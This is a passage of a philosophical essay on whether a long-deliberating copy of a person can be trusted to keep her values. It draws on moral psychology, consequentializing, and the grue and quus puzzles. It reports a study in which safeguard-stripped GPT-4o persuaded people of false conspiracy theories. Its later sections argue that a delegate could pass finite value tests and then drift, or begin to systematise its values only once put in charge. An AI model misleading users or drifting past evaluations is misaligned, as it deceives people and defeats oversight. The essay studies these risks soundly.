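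*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for factual beliefs. The researchers asked 1,092 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when they told it to argue against. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger, although nearly all the theories were false.

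Ana could apply the criterion to her copy by using fresh copies of her scan, which haven't deliberated. Her copy would present its argument about suffering to ten of them. It would then give ten others the best case it could make for the opposite view, that agony matters even more than Ana thinks. If it persuaded both groups, Ana could learn almost nothing about suffering from the fact that it had also persuaded her.

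But the criterion misses some manipulation and condemns some influences that we accept. People grow attached to their home town and family, and would have grown attached to different ones if born elsewhere, but we don't usually call this brainwashing. A subjectivist also can't object that the orator's success is a poor guide to some independent truth about values.

Some manipulation may work only because of its content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would make him one too. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors, and it couldn't have turned him into just any kind of person. One can see its effect as brainwashing or as insight into a more compelling way to live. The man knows he would take the more flattering view after reading the novel, but that doesn't settle whether he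 should read it. Ana would be in the same position if she knew in advance that the argument about suffering would persuade her.

Ana could at least forbid the copy from making false claims. When Costello and colleagues told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. This works because arguing for a false theory depends more on false evidence than arguing for a true one does. Part of the copy's argument is also factual, so Ana can check it by asking people who have survived terrible pain whether it broke the connection between one moment and the next, and whether it was bad for them. But even if the copy is right about the facts, she would still have to decide whether they make agony unimportant, which fact-checking can't settle.

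Hearing the best reply before judging again would also help. Participants whom the model had talked into a conspiracy theory later learned that it had misled them, and they discussed its false claims with another AI. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the model persuaded them. The admission of deceit may have caused part of this drop, so a rebuttal alone might have a smaller effect.

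But Ana shouldn't refuse every influence except argument. In an example of Carlsmith's, Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows the money could save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he saw those lives saved, he would want to give the money, even without hearing a new argument. Similarly, the merchant might learn more from seeing one slave auction than from reading any number of essays.

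Asking Ana afterwards whether she is glad she listened won't settle the matter. If the argument has changed her values, she will probably approve of it, as a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that a process can too easily produce someone who endorses it. Nearly any process could do this, including many that lead to opposite values.

Asking Ana beforehand has the reverse problem, because it leaves no way to correct her present opinions about persuasion. The merchant, for example, might refuse in advance to listen to anyone who had been enslaved. A stricter policy would count a change as a correction only if Ana had agreed beforehand to that kind of influence and still endorsed the result some weeks later, after hearing the reply. This would exclude more manipulation than either question alone, but the merchant's refusal would still block his correction.

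### Defending a verdict one never gave

To judge again, Ana also has to know what she thought before. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people notice when their own stated moral opinions have been reversed. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

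The questionnaire was rigged to reverse some of people's answers. Some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning, while the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked each person to read out three statements, two of them reversed, and explain the ratings.

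Participants noticed fewer than half the reversals, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the recorded explanations. By their unanimous judgment, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. Psychologists call the effect *choice blindness*.

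Later experiments have found the same effect elsewhere, at very different rates. In *Depolarizing American voters*, a study of political attitudes, participants corrected only 12 per cent of the altered answers in one experiment but 41 per cent in another. One possible reason is that the first used a magic trick, and people don't expect a paper survey to change. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers, then showed them the rejected answer as their choice. They failed to report 91 per cent of 200 such swaps, but they had no settled opinions about these texts, so this is less surprising than the result for moral views.

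Some people who accept a swapped choice may have noticed the swap and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, then sometimes showed them the one they hadn't chosen. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 92 per cent when the researchers included swaps that people identified afterwards. In a second experiment, with faces, the figures were 60 and 72 per cent. People's pupils also widened at swapped pictures they hadn't objected to. Many said they had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

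It is unclear whether this explains the moral experiment. Hall and colleagues gave people several chances to admit suspicions afterwards, and few did, but only those who did were asked to point out the altered statements. If people often notice a change without saying so, they know their own opinions better than the original result suggests. Ana's test would still have a problem, because someone who notices a mistake and goes along with it has endorsed a verdict she doesn't hold. Before judging again, Ana should reread her written verdict instead of relying on the copy's summary of it. She also shouldn't take her ability to defend the new verdict as proof that she believes it.

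### When only the firmest verdicts bind

Ana could let the copy overrule her except on the cases she is surest about. This would protect her verdict that agony matters, much like the short list of vetoes she might keep as a precaution. But the same rule would protect the merchant's verdict on slavery, because he is just as sure of it. Firm verdicts can also contradict each other, as Giovanni's may.

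Firmness is hard to measure, too. In the moral survey, people who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals. People who had rated a statement more extremely were better at noticing when that rating was reversed, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals that turned a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1. They may have done better partly because reversing an extreme rating changes it more, which makes the change easier to notice. A better test of firmness is whether Ana gives the same verdict repeatedly over several weeks and keeps it after hearing the best objections.

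Another refinement would be to bind the delegate only by verdicts that condemn something. Ana's certainty that ignoring agony is wrong would then count, but the merchant's certainty that slavery is permissible would not. This rule gets both cases right but fails in others. Many people in 1800 were just as sure that blasphemy deserved punishment, and the rule would require their delegates to go on condemning it for ever.

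The rule also lets the copy disagree with Ana wherever she is only moderately confident. If none of her verdicts about hunger were on the list, the copy could reject them all without breaking the rule.

### How much proof a change needs

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, examines a similar problem in a personal AI advisor that helps its user live by the user's own values. The advisor keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and gives advice meant to bring the user closer to the second. It therefore follows idealised values, but the ideal is the user's own and may change.

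Suppose a lapsed vegetarian, staying with a generous host, asks whether to eat the meat on offer. The advisor knows that the user wants to be a strict vegetarian and recommends refusing. The user answers that this isn't who they want to be. Lang gives three possible explanations:

- The advisor had the wrong picture of the user.
- The user's values have changed.
- The picture is still accurate, and the user is making excuses or lacks self-knowledge.

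Lang rejects two general policies for an advisor. An advisor that always accepts the user's latest word, which he calls chasing the horizon, will indulge excuses. One that always keeps to the values the user started with, which he calls dropping anchor, will miss real changes.

He mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong to do so. An advisor that trusted Huck's stated principles would have told him to turn Jim in. The merchant may resemble Huck. If the merchant would hide a runaway who came to his door, his delegate can appeal to something he already cares about, and its condemnation of slavery looks more like a correction.

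Lang proposes that the advisor and user reason together, each giving reasons the other can question. The more abrupt and important a change in the user's values is, and the weaker its apparent motive, the more the user must say to support it. The user need only show that their values have changed, not that the new ones are better. If the evidence is inconclusive, the advisor leaves its models unchanged and waits for more.

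In Ana's case the copy has changed, so the burden of proof falls on the copy. Since the change could be drift, the copy has to show that it repaired a mistake by Ana's standards. It still seems sensible for the burden to vary by case. The copy might need only a modest reason to overrule her on a close case, but a very strong one to abandon concern about agony. An argument she can't refute isn't enough, because a mind with a thousand years' practice could probably make many bad ones like that.

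Besides making a clever argument, the merchant's delegate can point to the merchant's false beliefs about enslaved parents, what he would do for a runaway, and his certainty that nobody may sell *his* children. He can check each of these himself, and a mistake about one needn't affect the others.

Reasoning together has its own dangers. Lang warns that users who think the advisor knows them better than they know themselves may accept false claims about their values, which then become true because they believe them. The method also doesn't guarantee good values, since an advisor might help an aspiring eugenicist become a more committed one, though Lang suggests that close self-examination may weaken bad values. And if the copy's reasons are beyond Ana's understanding, as galaxy Joe's were beyond Joe's, it can't meet the burden even when it is right. The burden makes the copy harder to believe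 when it has drifted, but it also means Ana will sometimes reject a real correction.

She can follow Lang in leaving some disagreements open. Suppose she has settled views on 100 cases and the copy rejects 12 of them. She traces five of the disagreements to false beliefs that she has checked for herself, and three to contradictions that the copy resolved by giving up the same verdict she would have. She counts the other four neither as corrections nor as proof of drift. If those four have nothing in common, she may decide to live with them. If they are all about suffering, she shouldn't act on any part of the ranking that depends on how much suffering matters.

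## Moral theories that agree on every case and differ on why

Suppose Ana's copy shares her settled view of every possible case, including cases that no human could understand. Nobody could test every case, but imagining such a test shows whether agreement about cases could ever be enough. The copy's reasons might still differ from hers. Both might refuse to kill one stranger to save two others, Ana because of what she would be doing to him and the copy because it would dislike having killed.

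Baumann (2025) argues that our considered judgments about cases *underdetermine* moral theories, meaning that several theories can fit all the judgments and still contradict one another about what makes acts right or wrong. He takes the idea from the philosophy of science, where philosophers following Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine have debated whether two theories could fit exactly the same observations but explain them in incompatible ways. Baumann replaces the observations with verdicts on cases. Two theories are *verdict-equivalent* if they give the same verdict on every case in a stated set, and here the set contains all possible cases.

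### Rewriting a ban as a ranking

Suppose Ben and Cleo are each about to murder someone, and Ana can stop them both only by killing an innocent man, Dev. Most people think she must not kill him. Philosophers call such a ban a *constraint*. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore defines a constraint as a ban on an act even when doing it would prevent two or more comparable acts by other people.

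Act consequentialism is the view that it is always right to bring about the best outcome. It seems to conflict with constraints, such as a ban on killing one person even to prevent two killings, because one killing is a better outcome than two. In 1993 the philosopher Jamie Dreier described a way to remove the conflict. The consequentialist treats whatever a theory counts against an act as a bad feature of the act's outcome. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* the theory.

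*Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of Baumann's book, divides the recipe into two moves. The first is to define an act's outcome broadly, as everything that would be true if someone performed it. If Ana kills Dev, the outcome includes the fact that she killed him as well as the effects of the killing. The second is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing. Comparing three ways of giving each killing a negative score shows why the recipe needs this second move. In Ben's version of the choice, he can prevent murders by Ana and Cleo only by killing Dev.

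| Score for each killing | Ana kills / refrains | Ben kills / refrains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, whoever commits it | −1 / −2 | −1 / −2 | Both should kill |
| −3 if Ana commits it, −1 otherwise | −3 / −2 | −1 / −4 | Only Ana should refrain |
| −3 if the chooser commits it, −1 otherwise | −3 / −2 | −3 / −2 | Both should refrain |

A ranking that counts all killings equally implies that Ana should kill Dev. Giving extra weight to Ana's killings corrects this, but it also implies that Ben should kill Dev to keep Ana from killing anyone. The ban on killing applies to both of them, so each needs a separate ranking that gives extra weight to their own killings. An outcome can then be better *relative to* Ana without being better *for* her, since she may gain nothing by refraining from killing.

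The weights determine how strict the ban is. With a weight of three, the ban no longer applies once a killing would prevent four others. A ban without exceptions needs an infinite weight, which is how *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats an absolute ban on lying.

The ranking may also have to depend on time. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) describes a footbridge case in which the chooser started the trolley that is about to kill five people. Pushing the large man would reduce the chooser's own murders from five to one, so the third way of scoring gives −3 for pushing and −15 for refraining. Anyone who thinks pushing is still wrong has to give extra weight to a killing the chooser would commit *now*.

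The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general version of the recipe. The theorist ranks the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. If such a ranking exists, the consequentialist theory that uses it agrees with the original in every possible world.

The method also works in reverse. To copy a consequentialist theory without mentioning outcomes, a theorist can list its verdicts as commands and then add a different explanation. For example, a follower of Kant might claim that we treat humanity as an end in itself exactly when we maximise total welfare while giving everyone's interests equal consideration. The result is a Kantian theory with utilitarian verdicts. Baumann admits that such a list may be much less systematic than a traditional theory.

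### Three theories that meet without a recipe

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues that the best versions of three rival theories agree, and he doesn't adjust one of them simply to copy another's verdicts. His argument is long and disputed, but Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, gives its outline:

1. In Parfit's version of Kant's ethics, we should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
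2. Everyone has reasons to want the outcomes that are best from an impartial point of view, and no other reasons decisively outweigh these.
3. The principles that everyone could rationally will are therefore the ones whose universal acceptance would make things go best. These are also the principles of rule consequentialism, which judges general rules by their results.
4. They are very probably also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the test in T. M. Scanlon's contractualism.

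If all this is right, the three theories have the same principles and therefore the same verdicts. Parfit compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. Critics have attacked the second step, since it's far from obvious that someone asked to make a large sacrifice could rationally will it. Defenders of all three traditions have also complained that Parfit misrepresents them.

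Baumann grants the argument but objects to Parfit's conclusion that the three groups don't deeply disagree. They agree about which acts are right but still disagree about why. A consequentialist believes that an act is right because of its results, and a Kantian believes that it is right because everyone could will the principle behind it.

### Which properties matter, and how

Dietrich and List (2017) formalize this distinction in *What Matters and How it Matters*. Let K be a situation in which someone has to choose, and [K] the set of available options. A theory's *rightness function*, R, gives the permissible options, R(K), in each situation. Verdict-equivalent theories have the same R.

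A theory also has a *reasons structure*, which consists of two things:

- N, which specifies the morally relevant properties in each situation.
- A weighing relation, ⊵, which compares sets of properties. S ⊵ T means that the properties in S outweigh those in T or are level with them.

If N(x, K) stands for the relevant properties that option x has in situation K, then

R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}

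In words, an option is permissible if no alternative beats it on the properties that matter.

Dietrich and List apply this to a story by Bernard Williams. A captain will kill ten people unless a visitor called Jim kills one. If the number of deaths is the only relevant property, and fewer deaths are better, Jim must kill. If it also matters whether the chooser does the killing, and this matters more than any number of deaths, he must refuse.

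Another theory says Jim must refuse because killing the prisoner would violate a status that every person has. Suppose that an option violates this status exactly when the chooser kills someone, and that the violation also outweighs any number of deaths. Jim's two reasons for refusing are different, so N is different, but R is the same. N and ⊵ together determine R, but more than one pair can produce the same R. Comparing Ana's verdicts with her copy's can therefore show at most that they have the same R.

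Dietrich and List also find limits to what a ranking can reproduce. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a polite guest never takes the largest piece of cake. When there is a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take either of the smaller two, so these must rank equally. When only those two are left, the guest must take the small one, so it must rank higher. No single ranking of the pieces fits both verdicts.

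A theorist could keep the ranking by counting "medium, when it is the largest left" as a separate option. But if every option includes a full description of the situation, no option appears twice, so some ranking will fit *any* set of verdicts. The ranking then only restates the verdicts, and its fit with them is no evidence that it explains them.

### Gimmicks, copies and translations

Robert Nozick complained in 1974 that a strategy much like consequentializing was gimmicky. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, another chapter of Baumann's book, responds by comparing consequentializing with a method for constructing rival scientific theories. The philosopher of science André Kukla starts with any theory and constructs another, in which the universe obeys the first theory whenever somebody is observing and follows different laws the rest of the time. Kukla admits the results are bizarre.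 Baumann thinks consequentializing is more respectable, because philosophers such as Sen and John Broome had already used similar ideas for other purposes. In any case, the charge matters less to Ana than to moral philosophers, because her copy could sincerely believe a gimmicky theory.

A more serious objection, which Hurley makes in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, is that the new theory's ranking may be an "explanatory fifth wheel". If the only reason for ranking Ana's killing of Dev so low is that she mustn't kill him, the ranking doesn't explain why she mustn't. Baumann replies that theorists just happened to find the ranking by starting from the ban on killing. Someone else could have reached it by adjusting their judgments about acts and outcomes to fit each other, as in reflective equilibrium.

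This reply shows that the ranking could be somebody's real reason, but not that it always is. If a copy of Ana had derived its ranking from the ban, its reason for sparing Dev would still be the ban, and Ana would have nothing new to worry about. She should worry about a copy that believes in the ranking for its own sake.

Dreier, by contrast, thinks a consequentialized theory and the original are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He suspects that when we call an outcome good, we say little more than that we should choose it. If so, two theories that recommend the same choices don't disagree about anything.

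Baumann replies that even if an act treats someone with respect exactly when it has the best outcome, we can still ask which of these makes it right. He borrows an example from S. Andrew Schroeder, another critic of Dreier. Frances Kamm holds that killing one person to save several is wrong because people are *inviolable*, meaning that others may not use them in this way. Nothing Ana does can make Dev more or less inviolable, so his status isn't an outcome she could promote. A consequentialist can count violations as bad, but Kamm's reason is a fact about Dev himself. Dreier could restate this explanation in terms of outcomes too, and Baumann doesn't claim to have refuted him.

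One way to judge the dispute is to ask whether a person could give up one explanation and keep the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two theories that both require whatever act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The first says the act is right because God wills it, and the second says it is right because it has the best outcome. Someone who stopped believing in God would lose the first explanation but could keep the second. By contrast, nobody who understands both temperature scales could believe that water is at 212 degrees Fahrenheit but not at 100 degrees Celsius. Dreier might say that people who hold the two theories differ in theology and not in morality. But Ana has to decide whether to trust a particular thinker, so it matters to her what would change that thinker's mind.

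*Looking Back and Ahead*, the last chapter of Baumann's book, suggests that theories with such different explanations might agree about everything because they have been under pressure to agree, which would make their agreement less of a coincidence. When critics produce a counterexample, a theory's defenders often adjust the theory to fit it. Consequentialists came to value more than pleasure, and some defenders of strict duties came to accept that one duty can outweigh another. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium also give some weight to the judgments they started with, which are often widely shared. Baumann calls these suggestions little more than guesses. But the same pressure would affect a copy that spent a thousand years fitting theories to Ana's remembered verdicts. It might match her verdicts very closely and still explain them in its own way.

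Baumann also concludes that if rival theories fit our verdicts equally well, and nothing else makes one more believable, we should withhold belief from all of them. Someone who preferred one for its simplicity, for example, would have to show that simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics. Ana wants to know whether she could accept the copy's explanation as her own, so she may not need to know which explanation is true.

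### Whether the reasons make a practical difference

If the copy agrees with Ana about every possible case, it also agrees with her about the futures in its ranking, because we can turn any two futures into a case by asking which one somebody should bring about. She may not understand the futures, but by assumption the copy gives the verdicts she would settle on if she did.

Two delegates that agree about every case but differ on why will also agree about what someone should do after acting, because that is another choice and so another possible case. Baumann discusses a president who could prevent a series of attacks by torturing a captured terrorist. Some philosophers think the president should do it even though it would be wrong, while consequentialists think it isn't wrong if it has the best results. The first group might add that the president should then apologise or resign, but delegates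 that disagreed about that would no longer agree about every case.

The delegate's reasons also make no difference once its work is finished. If two simulated humans in Christiano's proposal had different reasons but reported the same utility function, the AI would behave the same way whichever one it relied on. Ana could still prefer a copy that spares Dev for his own sake, much as people prefer a friend who visits out of affection to one who visits out of duty. But if she only wants a ranking to act on, and nobody will ever revise it, it is hard to say what she loses by using a copy with different reasons.

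The situation changes if the copy goes on thinking. Ana might give it another thousand years, or put it in charge of decisions as they arise. It will then meet new arguments, and its responses will depend partly on its reasons.

New facts about the world won't make two verdict-equivalent delegates disagree. If both learn that fish can suffer, they will still agree about fish farms, because they already agreed on the possible case in which fish suffer. Only a discovery about the reasons themselves, such as an argument that a supposed reason isn't one, can make them disagree.

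Adding cases in which the chooser accepts such an argument wouldn't solve this problem. If the tester asks what someone who has come to believe in killing Dev should do, both delegates answer by their present values and say that the person should refrain. Their answers don't show what either delegate would say if the delegate itself came to accept the argument.

### Two delegates and one discovery

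Take two copies of Ana that agree about every possible case. Both would spare Dev. The *status copy* gives Kamm's reason, that Dev is inviolable. The *ranking copy* believes that only outcomes matter, and that an outcome in which the chooser kills someone is much worse relative to the chooser. Now both read Muñoz, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People find consequentialism compelling because it seems that bringing about the best outcome can't be wrong.
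2. This seems compelling only if acting is simply a way of producing an outcome. Nothing except a bad outcome could then make an act wrong.
3. A consequentialist who accepts the ban has to say that killing one person is bad in itself, even when it leaves fewer people dead. This treats killing as worse than letting people die, whatever the effects.
4. But if killing is worse in itself, acting isn't simply a way of producing outcomes. An act can also be a response to something that is already there, such as a right or a promise.
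5. So a consequentialist who accepts the ban has undermined what made consequentialism compelling.

If both copies find this convincing, only the ranking copy has to revise its view, because the status copy never thought that only outcomes matter. The ranking copy could give up that belief and look for another reason to spare Dev. Or it could keep the belief and decide that a killing is no worse than the death it causes. Then one death is better than two, and it should kill Dev.

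If the ranking copy takes the second course, the two copies give opposite verdicts on Dev's case, though nothing about the case has changed. The ranking copy also ranks futures differently. A future in which the authorities kill a few innocent people each year to prevent a larger number of murders may move up its list. No test case could have distinguished the copies the day before, because they still agreed on every case.

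A different argument could have had the opposite effect. If both copies became convinced that no one has a status like inviolability, the status copy would need a new reason to spare Dev, while the ranking copy could keep its existing one. So Ana can't protect herself just by choosing the copy with the more traditional explanation.

People can lose their reason for a verdict and still hold the verdict. Many people who stop believing in God still think murder is wrong. The two copies might likewise keep agreeing if the ranking copy is more sure of its verdict about Dev than of consequentialism. But that too is a fact about how the copy reasons, and its earlier verdicts don't reveal it.

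If the copies do reach different verdicts, Ana's reason for sparing Dev helps to decide which of them has drifted. If she would spare him because of what killing would do to *him*, Muñoz's argument gives her no reason to change her mind, and the ranking copy's new verdict is drift. If she believes that only outcomes matter, and would still believe it after reading Muñoz, the same change might be a correction. Her verdict is consistent with either reason, so she would have to ask both herself and the copy why Dev should live.

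## Values that agree on the tested cases and differ on new ones

The two copies that spared Dev for different reasons agreed about every possible case, but no real test can cover nearly that many. Ana might judge a few hundred cases, and her copy could match her on all of them and still rank a future she would hate first. Their verdicts would then differ on a case that nobody had thought to include in the test.

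The argument that this can happen has three premises:

1. A test contains a finite number of cases.
2. Any finite set of verdicts fits many value systems, and these give different verdicts on other cases.
3. Deliberation can lead a delegate from the person's values to one of these other systems.

If all three claims are true, a delegate can drift and still pass the test. The claim that the same verdicts fit many value systems is less obvious than the fact that tests are finite, and two famous puzzles help explain it.

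### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman, whose account of inference lies behind reflective equilibrium, invented the word *grue* to show how little a run of observations settles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before a certain time *t* and found them all green. Goodman's definition is that something is grue if either

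- somebody examines it before *t* and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is both green and grue, so the notebook fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the "green" hypothesis predicts that the first emerald dug up after *t* will be green, while the "grue" hypothesis predicts that it will be blue.

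Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue just because its definition mentions a time. He defined a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if somebody examines them before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for them it would be green whose definition mentions a time.

One can treat Ana's verdicts the same way. Suppose her test ends on 31 December. One value system condemns letting people go hungry. Another condemns it in every case described on or before 31 December and is indifferent to it in all cases first described later. Both fit everything the copy said during the test.

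Saul Kripke's puzzle, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is about arithmetic. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Somebody now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says you have always meant quus by "plus", so you should have answered 5. All your earlier sums fit both functions. You could appeal to a general rule you learned at school, but the sceptic can reinterpret that rule's words too.

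Goodman asks which prediction the evidence supports. Ana has the same question about her copy, because she knows some of its verdicts and wants to predict the rest. Kripke asks what could make it true that you meant one function rather than the other, even if somebody knew everything about your past and your mind. For Ana, the question is whether anything about her settles what her own values imply for futures unlike any she has considered.

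What she would say if asked may not settle which rule she is following, because people's dispositions are limited too. Some numbers are too long for any brain to add. One could say that she would add them correctly if her brain were the size of the universe. The encyclopedia's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports Paul Boghossian's reply that with such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen, and this doesn't give her the potential to become world chess champion. The same objection applies to galaxy Joe, since what Joe would value with a brain the size of a galaxy may not tell us what his present values imply.

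If Ana's values don't settle a question, a copy that answers it hasn't clearly drifted from them. She has more reason to worry when her values do settle the question and the copy gives a different answer.

### From possible rivals to plausible ones

Because of puzzles like these, the philosopher Marcus Arvan calls the attempt to align AI "a fool's errand" in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses quus to make the more modest argument that a language model's correct use of a word on inputs close to its training data doesn't by itself justify expecting the word to keep its meaning on very different ones.

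A hypothesis can fit all the evidence and still be very unlikely. Every loaf so far fits the hypothesis that bread nourishes people until midnight tonight and poisons them afterwards, but we go on eating bread because that hypothesis is so improbable. The puzzles alone therefore don't show that alignment is hopeless, any more than they show that it is hopeless to predict whether tomorrow's bread will be poisonous. When two hypotheses fit a perfect score equally well, the score doesn't change the odds between them. If Ana thought before the test that there was one chance in a billion that her copy would stop caring about hunger on 31 December, she can still think so afterwards.

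So the argument works only if there are rival values that a delegate might really come to hold. Someone should be able to state these values in ordinary terms, and a person who began with Ana's values should be able to reach them by steps that seemed reasonable at the time.

Rivals can be ordinary, like the direct translator and the human simulator in the diamond example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even perfectly correct labels leave open which of two such goals an AI will learn. Ana's verdicts could similarly leave doubt between two values that nearly everyone has.

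### Ana's welfare and autonomy

Suppose Ana cares about two things. *Welfare* is how well people's lives go, and *autonomy* is how far people run their own lives. She compares two options by adding up the differences:

score = (weight on welfare × difference in welfare) + (weight on autonomy × difference in autonomy)

Ana prefers the first option if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. She gives welfare and autonomy a weight of 1 each. After a thousand years, her copy gives welfare a weight of 1.9 and autonomy a weight of 0.1. The table shows some comparisons, with invented numbers for the differences.

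| First option, compared with second | Welfare | Autonomy | Ana's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach adults to read, instead of holding a firework display | +2 | +1 | +3 | +3.9 |
| Free workers from debt bondage, instead of repairing their huts | +3 | +2 | +5 | +5.9 |
| Let parents choose their children's careers, instead of the children | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2.1 |
| Make seat belts compulsory, instead of optional | +3 | −1 | +2 | +5.6 |
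| Sell strong painkillers freely, instead of on prescription | −4 | +1 | −3 | −7.5 |
| A future of managed contentment, instead of the world as it is | +6 | −8 | −2 | +10.6 |

Ana and the copy agree on the first five. The last is a future in which everyone is healthy and cheerful, and a machine chooses their work, their friends and the person they marry. Ana would rather keep the world as it is, but the copy strongly prefers that future.

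Ana and the copy disagree only when one option offers more welfare and the other more autonomy. In those cases, Ana chooses the option with more autonomy if the gap in autonomy is larger than the gap in welfare. The copy chooses it only if the gap in autonomy is more than 19 times as large, because its weight on welfare (1.9) is 19 times its weight on autonomy (0.1). In the first three cases, one option offers more of both. Welfare and autonomy conflict in the seat belt and painkiller cases, but the gap in welfare is larger, so Ana and the copy both choose the option with more welfare.

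We can draw each case as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The arrow goes right by the difference in welfare and up by the difference in autonomy, with negative differences going left or down. A straight line through the arrows' shared starting point separates those Ana favours from those she rejects. The copy's line is 42 degrees from hers. Ana and the copy give opposite verdicts on any arrow in the two 42-degree wedges between the lines, which together cover 84 of the 360 degrees, or 23 per cent.

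If the cases pointed in all directions equally often, Ana would soon find the change. The chance that 20 random cases all missed it would be

(1 − 0.233)^20 = 0.005

or half a per cent. But ordinary cases don't point in all directions equally often. People who escape from poverty, illness or violence usually live better *and* have more say over their lives. The next table shows what happens as the differences in welfare and autonomy become more closely correlated, assuming that both follow bell curves with the same spread.

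| Correlation between the differences | Cases on which Ana and the copy disagree | Chance that 20 random cases all miss the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 66% |

Ana's mistake would lie more in where her cases came from than in how many she used. At a correlation of 0.99, she would need about 260 random cases to match 20 that pointed in all directions. If every case were like the five on which they agree, even a million would not be enough. By the 3/*n* rule, a perfect score on 1,000 such cases would put the disagreement rate below about 0.3 per cent, but only for cases of that kind.

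Choices that do separate two values can reveal their weights precisely. In a simple firefighting task, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an algorithm to infer how a simulated agent weighed two values. When the true weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the algorithm estimated 0.201 and 0.800, and it predicted more than 99 per cent of the agent's preferences. The agent had only two values and followed them consistently, so this case was much easier than Ana's.

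### How a copy could arrive there

A copy's exchange rate between welfare and autonomy could rise gradually from 1 to 19 over ten centuries, by about a third each century. The copy reads a great deal about poverty and disease, but it lives in a comfortable house where nobody interferes with it, so it may seldom think about losing control of one's life. Its new weights fit the verdicts it remembers whenever it checks, because most of those verdicts are about cases in which welfare and autonomy favor the same option. The copy would therefore get no more warning than Ana. The kidney study may include a similar change in 49 people, who answered the repeated pairs consistently while the models fitted to all their answers shifted.

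A copy's values could also drift as it simplifies them. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Physicists similarly came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example for values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions.

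Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, meaning keeping the values one already has. Utilitarians strongly favour simplicity. Many people simplify their values less drastically when they come to treat harm as the centre of morality and other concerns, such as purity or loyalty, as ways of preventing harm. They still condemn most of what they condemned before, but are much less likely to condemn somebody for eating a dead person who had agreed to be eaten.

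Suppose Ana's copy notices that keeping promises, being fair and respecting autonomy nearly always make people's lives go better, and it begins to value them only for that reason. It still thinks the nurse should keep her promise, because patients who can't rely on nurses suffer. Its verdict changes only when breaking promises or overriding people's choices would clearly make lives go better, as in the case of managed contentment.

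The copy's values may not have changed yet when Ana tests it. Ngo suggests that an unfamiliar situation can prompt an agent to systematise its values, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. If so, the copy could sincerely answer every test case by Ana's values, then start to simplify those values once somebody puts it in charge. Fixing the copy's ranking before the test would protect the ranking from this change, but not any decisions the copy makes later.

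Ngo doesn't think systematisation is always bad. For example, it can extend a person's concern for friends and family to people everywhere. He also gives reasons to expect advanced AIs to systematise less than people do. Human brains are smaller and have less data to learn from, so we may have a greater need for simplicity. People also seem to feel the strongest urge to systematise in morality, whereas few of us try to derive our taste in food from a principle. Neither point would reassure Ana much, because her delegate is a human mind thinking about morality.

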